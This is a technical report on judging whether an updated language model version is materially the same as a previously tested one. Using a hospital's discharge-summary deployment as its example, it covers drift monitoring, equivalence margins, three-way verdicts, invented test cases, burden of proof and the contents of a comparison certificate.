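A daily check with a 5% false-alarm rate produces about 18 false alarms a year (365 × 0.05) if the model never changes, and an hourly check produces about 438. Staff who receive a false alarm every three weeks will soon stop investigating alarms.

A Bonferroni correction for 365 checks lowers the threshold for each p-value from 5% to about 0.014%, which keeps the chance of any false alarm in the year below 5%. A permutation test then needs at least 7,299 shuffles, because fewer shuffles cannot produce a p-value that small. The correction also makes modest changes much harder to detect.

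A second check is often more practical. If a daily test at the 5% level triggers an immediate retest at the 1% level, both will raise a false alarm on about 0.05% of days, or once in five and a half years. This rate holds only if the two tests are independent, so the retest needs a new sample from the current model and, ideally, a new reference sample. Any reference sample has to come from the period when the hospital tested the version.

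Chauvin and colleagues used a deliberately strict rule for their hourly checks. They compared each day's answers with those of the day before, and counted a change only if S was above 1 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. This rule suits detecting sudden changes but could miss a slow drift, because each comparison goes back only one day. The hospital should instead compare new answers with those it stored when it tested the version.

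They also suggest trying CUSUM, a sequential method that the statistician Page introduced in 1954. It accumulates weak evidence from successive checks instead of judging each one alone:

C_t = max(0, C_{t−1} + z_t − k)

Here z_t is today's distance from the reference, in standard deviations above its normal average, and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. With k = 0.5, values of z_t of 0.2, 1.4, 1.1 and 1.9 on four days give running totals of 0, 0.9, 1.5 and 2.9. The alarm sounds when the total passes a limit.

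If the distances are independent and normally distributed, CUSUM with a limit of 5 raises a false alarm about once in 930 days and detects a lasting shift of one standard deviation after about 10 days on average. A single-day threshold with the same false-alarm rate would take about 52 days to detect that shift. Testers could also use the betting test by Richter and colleagues, which they can check as often as they like without raising its false-alarm rate.

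### What an alarm should trigger

Like a rejection from any distribution test, an alarm is evidence of a change but not that the change matters. It also doesn't show whether the cause was new weights, a new chip or a tokenizer setting. Chauvin and colleagues accordingly propose their method as a cheap first check that prompts a fuller investigation. For the hospital, that could mean these steps:

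1. Repeat the check with new answers, through the access route the doctors use.
2. Look for changes on the hospital's side, such as an edited prompt or a software update.
3. Read the provider's changelog and ask the provider what it changed.
4. Run a small, fixed set of difficult past cases, such as patients with several allergies, and compare the summaries with the stored ones.
5. If any of those summaries are worse, or nobody can explain the alarm, repeat the full tests against the hospital's margins.

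The fourth step can reveal a serious fault within an hour, but its cases are unusually difficult, so the hospital's margins don't apply to them. Until the fifth step is complete, pharmacists could check every summary, or the hospital could return to an earlier snapshot if the provider still offers one.

After the new behaviour passes the full tests, the staff should record a new reference for the monitor, which would otherwise keep raising alarms about a change they have already accepted. The baseline for the margins should still be the last full assessment.

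The hospital should also run the difficult cases once a month, even when there has been no alarm. The Claude Code changes of 2026 would not have triggered a monitor on the API, and the hospital's supplier could change its product in the same way.

### How long a finding stays informative

If a test finds that a model snapshot omitted an allergy in 0.1% of cases in March, that result remains true after the provider changes the service, but it may no longer describe the model that doctors are using in June. Iacono distinguishes the age of a tested model from the "currency" of a claim, which is how well the evidence still supports the claim after models and products have changed.

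In a July 2026 audit of 40 studies, 35 had tested at least one model family that already had a public successor when the study appeared. Only three had clearly rerun any of their tests on a successor. The median age of the newest model tested was 395 days in journal articles and 56 days in preprints, which researchers post before peer review. But three preprints posted on 15 July 2026 had tested no model less than about 15 months old.

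Iacono argues that some claims age much faster than others. The examples in this table apply his categories to the hospital:

| Kind of claim | How quickly it ages | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Current ability or rank | Quickly, after a major release or a change of harness | This is the most accurate model for summaries |
| Behaviour of a deployed service | Quickly, if the product, access route or policy changes | The service refuses 2% of requests |
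| Patterns of error | It varies, and a pattern may outlast the score | The model confuses drugs with similar names |
| Effects on people and institutions | Often more slowly | Doctors check summaries less carefully after a few months |

Nobody has validated the proposed categories. Iacono coded the studies alone and did not estimate a rate of decay, so the hospital cannot use his audit to set an expiry date for its tests.

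The monitoring studies give a rough idea of how often services change. Log-probability tracking detected 37 suspected changes in 42.8 endpoint-years, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. B3IT detected 8 in about 3.3 endpoint-years, or 2.4 per endpoint per year. If changes arrive at random, a service has about a 65% chance of going six months without one at the lower rate and 30% at the higher. Rates varied widely between providers, from none at OpenAI to 2.2 a year at Fireworks in the first study, and they include detectable changes whether or not they are material. After a year of monitoring, the hospital's own record would be a better guide.

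Iacono recommends deciding in advance what will prompt a new test: a major successor, the withdrawal of the tested model, a material change in tools or routing, or a fixed review date. A successor gives the hospital a reason to consider switching, but it doesn't invalidate the results for a snapshot that remains available and unchanged. A change in tools or routing may invalidate them. The review date matters most when the provider discloses little, because the hospital may never learn if one of the other events occurs.

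## Reach a verdict and write the certificate

The hospital now has results for each trait, a distribution test, a list of described differences and whatever the provider has disclosed about the model's lineage. It needs a rule for turning this evidence into a verdict, because staff who weighed it afresh each time could too easily reach whichever verdict suited them.

### Three possible verdicts

For each trait, testers calculate a 90% confidence interval for the difference between the versions and compare it with the margin. If the whole interval lies beyond the margin, the difference is material. If the whole interval lies within the margin, the difference is immaterial. If the interval crosses the margin, the test has not settled the matter. The verdict on the new version is then:

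- materially distinct, if the difference on at least one trait is material
- equivalent within the stated margins, if the difference on every trait is immaterial
- undecided, in all other cases

If the margins are one-sided, like the hospital's, "equivalent" means only that the new version is not worse than its predecessor by more than the margin, so an improved version passes.

When several traits are tested, a verdict of "materially distinct" needs stronger evidence on each one, because a false alarm on any of them would produce that verdict. With four traits, a Bonferroni correction replaces the 90% interval for each trait with a 97.5% interval, which extends 2.24 standard errors either side of the estimate instead of 1.645. A verdict of "equivalent" doesn't need this correction.

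If a distribution test detects a difference, staff examine the responses, and any important difference they find becomes a new trait with its own margin and new test cases. The certificate records the model's lineage, but lineage doesn't affect the verdict on behaviour.

"Undecided" is necessary because a small test often cannot support either of the other verdicts. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) proposes similar verdicts of pass, fail and inconclusive for AI agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out tasks in several steps. Suppose an agent must succeed at least 85% of the time, and it succeeds in 90% of its test runs. With the type of confidence interval used in the paper, the lower end at 95% confidence is 79% after 50 runs, 83% after 100 and 85.1% after 200, so only the 200-run test supports a pass.

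Testers can also make a procedure more decisive without making it more reliable. Ceross and Zhu (2026), in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, simulated audits of whether updating a model had widened or narrowed the gap in its accuracy between two groups of people. They knew the true answer, so they could count the mistakes. In one set of 2,000 audits, they compared two ways of placing the confidence interval, using the same data and intervals of the same width:

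| Way of placing the interval | Correct verdicts | Wrong verdicts | Inconclusive | Share of verdicts that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile | 78 | 3 | 1,919 | 3.7% |
| Basic | 376 | 43 | 1,581 | 10.3% |

Thirteen of the 43 wrong verdicts were that the gap had narrowed by more than the margin when it had not. A tester who looked only at how often each method produced a verdict would have chosen the method with more mistakes.

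The table also shows why a 5% error rate can mislead, since the rate is a share of all tests, including the undecided ones. If a method reaches a verdict in 20% of tests and is wrong in 4% of all tests, a fifth of its verdicts are wrong.

### Fix the rule before seeing the results

Testers who choose the margin after seeing the interval can always make it wide enough to call the versions equivalent. An interval from −1 to 4 points, for example, shows equivalence with a margin of 5 points but leaves the verdict undecided with a margin of 3. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), a study of changes in automated judges, reports the smallest margin that would have contained each interval, but explains that these margins only rule out larger effects and do not establish equivalence. One replication could rule out only effects above 0.427 standard deviations, and the paper treats that result as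 inconclusive.

How testers combine the results matters as much as the margins. *MERCI Cards* (2026) proposes a format for reporting evaluations in high-stakes fields, in which the team sets a minimum score for each dimension before testing. The team that tried out the format set no minimums, and reported this as a finding. Its system averaged 0.92, which looks like a pass, but it would have failed on two dimensions with a minimum of 0.80 for each.

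An undecided verdict often leads to more testing, which raises the chance of a false result. Choi and colleagues recommend that anyone who expects to add data divide the permitted error among the planned verdicts in advance. The hospital could plan two rounds with an error rate of 2.5% in each, instead of one round at 5%, and publish both results.

The three examples below are invented. They use the hospital's four margins, and each version answers every test case once. "Worse" counts the test cases that only the new version failed, and "better" counts those that only the old one failed. A positive change means more failures. The allergy tests include only the one in ten patients who have an allergy, so their margin is 1 point instead of 0.1.

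### Invented case: a compressed copy

The provider replaces the model with a compressed copy that is cheaper to run. A distribution test on the text gives a p-value of 0.001, so the copy almost certainly writes differently. The hospital's tests give these results:

| Trait | Cases | Worse / better | Change in points | 90% interval | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dosage errors | 3,000 | 31 / 28 | +0.10 | −0.32 to 0.52 | 1 |
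| Omitted allergies | 1,500 | 12 / 10 | +0.13 | −0.38 to 0.65 | 1 |
| Refusals | 3,000 | 24 / 27 | −0.10 | −0.49 to 0.29 | 1.5 |
| Missing warnings | 3,000 | 66 / 60 | +0.20 | −0.42 to 0.82 | 1.5 |

All four intervals end below their margins, so the copy is equivalent within those margins. Staff read 100 pairs of summaries to find out what the distribution test had detected, and the only difference they found was shorter sentences. The hospital had already decided that style was immaterial.

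Further testing could overturn the verdict. Damage from compression might be concentrated in a small group of cases, such as patients who take ten or more drugs, and an average over 3,000 cases could hide it. The hospital would then need a separate trait and margin for that group. The verdict also wouldn't apply to a publisher that cares about sentence length.

### Invented case: a light fine-tune

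The provider briefly fine-tunes the model to be more careful with medical requests, then accurately announces that the model's score on a medical exam is unchanged.

| Trait | Cases | Worse / better | Change in points | 90% interval | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong exam answers | 2,000 | 78 / 80 | −0.10 | −1.13 to 0.93 | None |
| Dosage errors | 1,500 | 14 / 15 | −0.07 | −0.66 to 0.52 | 1 |
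| Omitted allergies | 1,500 | 11 / 9 | +0.13 | −0.36 to 0.62 | 1 |
| Refusals | 1,500 | 75 / 15 | +4.00 | 2.97 to 5.03 | 1.5 |
| Missing warnings | 1,500 | 33 / 36 | −0.20 | −1.11 to 0.71 | 1.5 |

The new version is materially distinct. The stricter 97.5% interval for the increase in refusals runs from 2.6 to 5.4 points, still entirely above the margin. Refusals rose from 2% to 6%, or about 80 more a month, and the doctors have time to handle only 30 more.

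A gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance, so more cases of the same kind would probably not change the verdict, but a fault in the measurement might. If the automated judge counted "I can't confirm this dose" as a refusal, staff would need to correct the scoring rule and grade both versions again. If a new safeguard filter had caused the refusals, the verdict would still hold for the service the doctors use, but it would not show that fine-tuning had changed the model's behaviour. If the provider solved the problem with a new system prompt, the hospital would have to test that configuration separately.

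### Invented case: a new model under a new name

The provider trains a model from scratch, gives it a new name and charges more for it. The hospital has time for only 300 cases of each kind.

| Trait | Cases | Worse / better | Change in points | 90% interval | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dosage errors | 300 | 5 / 3 | +0.67 | −0.88 to 2.22 | 1 |
| Omitted allergies | 300 | 3 / 3 | 0 | −1.34 to 1.34 | 1 |
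| Refusals | 300 | 3 / 5 | −0.67 | −2.22 to 0.88 | 1.5 |
| Missing warnings | 300 | 9 / 7 | +0.67 | −1.53 to 2.86 | 1.5 |

No difference is close to significant (the smallest McNemar p-value is 0.73), but three of the four intervals cross their margins, so the verdict is undecided. The model's new name and separate training don't change the verdict.

More cases could lead to either of the other verdicts. If the two models have the same true rate of dosage errors, about 1,650 cases would give an 80% chance of showing that the new one is within the margin. (This uses the earlier sample-size formula for equivalence, with 6.2 in place of 8.6 because the margin is one-sided.) If the new model's true rate is 0.67 points higher, as in the sample, an 80% chance of showing this would take about 15,000 cases. In that case, adding a check on dosages might be better for the hospital than more testing.

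### What each mistake costs

If the hospital calls a changed version "the same", it relies on safety evidence about a model it no longer uses. Ceross and Zhu point out that false reassurance can also discourage further investigation, so the mistake may last a long time.

If the hospital calls an unchanged version "new", it may pay for an assessment it doesn't need. Bhardwaj estimates that running each of 50 tasks 100 times to check an agent for regressions would cost $25,000 to $75,000, at $5 to $15 a run. A buyer can also pay extra for a model that is no better for the buyer's purpose. In Ferrario's example, airport authorities who learn that two identification systems count as the same could buy the cheaper one or ask for the faster one at the same price.

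A simple calculation shows how the two costs affect the decision. Let p be the probability that the new version is materially worse. Treating it as the same has an expected cost of p × C_same, where C_same is the cost of using a worse version without noticing. Assessing it as new has an expected wasted cost of (1 − p) × C_new, where C_new is the cost of the assessment. The hospital should treat the version as the same only if

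p < C_new / (C_new + C_same)

If an assessment costs £20,000 and a year with an undetected worse version would cost £380,000, the limit is 20,000 / (20,000 + 380,000), or 5%. If the two mistakes cost the same, the limit is 50%. The probability compared with this limit depends on both the test result and what the hospital knew beforehand, such as whether the provider had changed the weights, so it is not the same as the test's error rate. If the hospital is unwilling to put a price on harm to patients, it can still agree on which mistake is worse.

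### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof should fall on whoever wants the verdict that would do more harm if it were wrong. An undecided verdict then still leads to a definite action:

| Decision | Costlier mistake | What someone must show | Action if undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to reuse an old safety approval | Treating a changed version as the same | Equivalence within the margins | Assess the new version |
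| Whether to pay more for a "new" model | Treating an unchanged version as new | A material improvement | Pay the old price |
| Whether to lift a warning about a known fault | Treating a faulty version as repaired | A material reduction in the fault | Keep the warning |

In the invented case of the separately trained model, the hospital should therefore neither rely on its old approval nor pay the higher price. These decisions are consistent because the provider has shown neither that the new model is equivalent to the old one nor that it is better.

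European law already works this way for medical devices. As Ferrario explains, a manufacturer may use clinical data from an existing device to support a new one if it shows that the two are technically, biologically and clinically equivalent. The manufacturer must give sound scientific reasons and have adequate access to the data on the existing device. A similar rule for language models would make it harder to claim equivalence to a competitor's closed model, because the claimant would know little about it.

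Someone who has to prove equivalence doesn't have to repeat the whole evaluation. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) argues that after an update, testers need to revisit only the parts whose assumptions have changed. They can often keep the task definitions and scoring rules, but they need new evidence about the outputs if the model has changed materially. The paper adds that evidence about an earlier model does not become "applicable by default" just because models are replaced quickly. It recommends more retesting when the stakes are high or the provider reveals little about the change.

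The standard of proof can also vary between traits. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), a proposed method for testing business agents, runs each test case several times and counts it as passed only if every run succeeds. All the cases for safety rules must pass, but for ordinary rules a threshold such as 95% is enough. The safety standard is hard to meet if there are many cases. A model that breaks a rule in 2% of runs has a 90% chance of passing all five runs of one case (0.98⁵), but only a 0.6% chance of passing all five runs of each of 50 cases (0.98²⁵⁰).

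A two-sided equivalence test is the wrong choice when only a decline would do harm. *AltRA-Test* (2026) is about whether a language model can replace human annotators. In its simulations, a model that was better than the humans passed a one-sided test 98.4% of the time but an equivalence test only 3% of the time. The equivalence test also needed substantially more items. A hospital that required strict equivalence could therefore run a larger test and still reject a safer model.

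### Who should test, and with what access

The developer has the weights, the training records and the old checkpoints, but it also has the most to gain from a convenient verdict. The hospital has realistic cases and a direct interest in the truth, but it usually sees only the text. An independent evaluator can combine some of the advantages of both if the developer provides:

- both versions under fixed snapshot names for as long as the tests last
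- control over the settings, including the safeguards and fallbacks if the comparison concerns the weights
- the full responses and the usage records
- the lineage records, and the weights if the verdict depends on them
- permission to publish the result, whatever it is

Contracts may hinder outside testing. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. Six had terms of service that either explicitly restricted benchmarking or prohibited some competitive uses in a way that might discourage outside testers. The paper proposes legal protection for benchmarking in the public interest.

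Checking a claim about a training recipe requires deeper access, because an auditor has to repeat the training. Choi and colleagues note that a few runs can expose a false claim. If a recipe fails in at most 3.8% of runs, an auditor who repeats it five times would see two or more failures at most about 1.3% of the time.

If evaluators send detailed results to the developer, and the developer adjusts the model in response, the same test no longer provides independent evidence about the adjusted model, even if everyone acted in good faith. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) makes this point about robots that help to improve themselves, and it applies equally to repeated testing of language models. Evaluators should keep some test cases secret and use them only for the final verdict.

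As a practical compromise, a plant variety office may supervise a trial that the breeder runs. Similarly, an AI developer could run the expensive tests while an outside evaluator chooses some of the cases, observes the work and regrades a sample of the answers.

### How incentives can bias the comparison

A developer has reason to call an update the same model when a new one would need an expensive assessment, and to call it a new model when trying to get customers to upgrade. Ferrario warns that vague legal wording may encourage providers to exploit the ambiguity and avoid reassessment. A comparison involves enough legitimate choices that a developer can favour either conclusion without falsifying a result.

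A developer that wants to show that a new version is much the same as its predecessors could test traits the update was unlikely to affect, compare the new version only with the last small release, or run too few tests for any difference to be statistically significant. A developer that wants to show improvement could compare the new version with a much older model, or report only the best of many measures, some of which will look better by chance.

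Choosing the best training run has a similar effect. Choi and colleagues found two model cards stating that the released model was the best of three runs. If scores are normally distributed across runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of three will average about 1.7 points above the recipe's true mean.

Several measures limit these choices:

- The user or regulator chooses the traits that bear on its decision, and the developer may add others.
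- The comparison always includes the last fully assessed version.
- The testers lodge the rule with an outside party before the first run.
- The published results include every test and every run, even those the developer would prefer to discard.

The burden of proof also discourages small tests. A developer that wants to reuse old safety evidence gains nothing from one, because the verdict will be undecided.

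Publishers are unlikely to adopt these measures voluntarily, since Choi and colleagues expect them to gain little from reporting their own failures. They suggest that websites that host models could add the fields to their standard templates, and that buyers and regulators could demand them. They also acknowledge that no outsider can confirm that a developer has counted every past run.

### What developers and evaluators publish now

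Developers publish a good deal about safety, but outsiders often cannot connect it to the model they use. Abraham and Bucknall found the following among their nine providers:

| Practice | Providers |
|---|---|
| Use dated or otherwise versioned identifiers | 9 |
| Publish quantitative safety results | 7 |
| Publish safety comparisons between versions | 6 |
| Document identifiers that customers can fix to one snapshot | 5 |
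| Publish a central list of the snapshots their aliases point to | 2 |
| Let outsiders verify that the served model is the evaluated one | 0 |

One person did the scoring, and a co-author then checked the evidence. The figures cover only what outsiders can see in public documents and through ordinary access, and the providers may keep better records internally.

Nobody appears to have systematically compared developers' system cards with outside evaluators' reports. The documents discussed earlier suggest that the quality of reporting is mixed. Anthropic gave standard errors for one benchmark in its card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. In its card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI described one regression only as "not statistically significant", and warned that its figures for older models might not come from the versions it tested at launch.

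Outside evaluators did better on some of these points. METR published an interval for GPT-5.6 Sol, ARC Prize offered one harness for every provider, and the UK AI Security Institute reported the number of scenarios and runs in its study of unsanctioned attacks. These few examples come from prominent organisations, so they don't show what is typical of either group.

Results for each item would be the most useful addition, because readers could then pair the answers, calculate churn and apply their own margins. Developers have a good reason not to publish the questions, which could end up in later models' training data, but they could publish a coded identifier for each question and whether each version answered it correctly. Under the reporting format proposed in *Evaluation Cards* (2026), evaluators would also explain which prompts, scoring rules, temperatures and access conditions make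 a comparison fair, and how they allowed for uncertainty.

### What the certificate should contain

A certificate should give another tester enough information to repeat the comparison and a user enough to see whether it applies to them. In Abraham and Bucknall's scheme, a published evaluation is traceable to a served model only if it names a unique identifier, that model is still accessible, and the method is detailed enough for an outsider to repeat. The table adapts these conditions, along with fields from Choi and colleagues' recipe card and Ferrario's audit checklist, to the invented case of the compressed copy:

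| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Identifiers | Snapshot names of both versions, the access route and the test dates |
| Lineage | Compressed copy of the old checkpoint, according to the provider |
| Settings | The hospital's system prompt, temperature, reasoning effort, safeguards and fallback, identical for both versions |
| Decision | Whether the old approval for drafting discharge summaries still holds |
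| Traits and margins | The hospital's four traits, with one-sided margins and the reason for each |
| Decision rule | Three verdicts, with the date on which staff fixed the rule |
| Sample | 3,000 past cases and 1,500 from patients with allergies, one answer per version |
| Results | Counts of worse and better cases, intervals, the distribution test, the same-against-same test and a file of results by case |
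| Verdict | Equivalent within the stated margins |
| Scope | Adult patients and notes in English, with no claim about other uses |
| Evidence carried over | The earlier approval for this task, but not the general safety tests |
| Expiry | After 12 months, or earlier if the provider changes the service or an unexplained monitoring alarm occurs |
| Responsibility | Who ran the tests, who paid, who set the margins and who accepted the remaining risk |

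The scope should describe the population precisely, because a different mix of people can reverse a result. Ceross and Zhu compared updated models with unchanged ones in an example using US employment data. Updating narrowed the gap in false-positive rates between two racial groups by 0.69 percentage points when every record counted equally, but widened it by 0.53 points when they weighted the records to represent the population. Both calculations used the same models and predictions.

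If the verdict is "materially distinct", the certificate should identify the trait that failed, the evidence that no longer applies and the assessment that must follow. If it is "undecided", the certificate should give the intervals and how many more cases might settle the matter. Choi and colleagues compare a claim that is "not established" to a drug label stating that safety in children has not been established. Such a label doesn't mean that the drug is unsafe for children.

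The wording should also tie the result to its date. Iacono recommends sentences of the form "snapshot X, run on date Y, achieved Z under configuration C" rather than general claims about language models. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) likewise requires evidence about a changing system to carry timestamps and links to earlier versions. If the hospital later corrects or extends its tests, it should add a dated supplement and leave the original verdict on record, so anyone who relied on it can see what changed.
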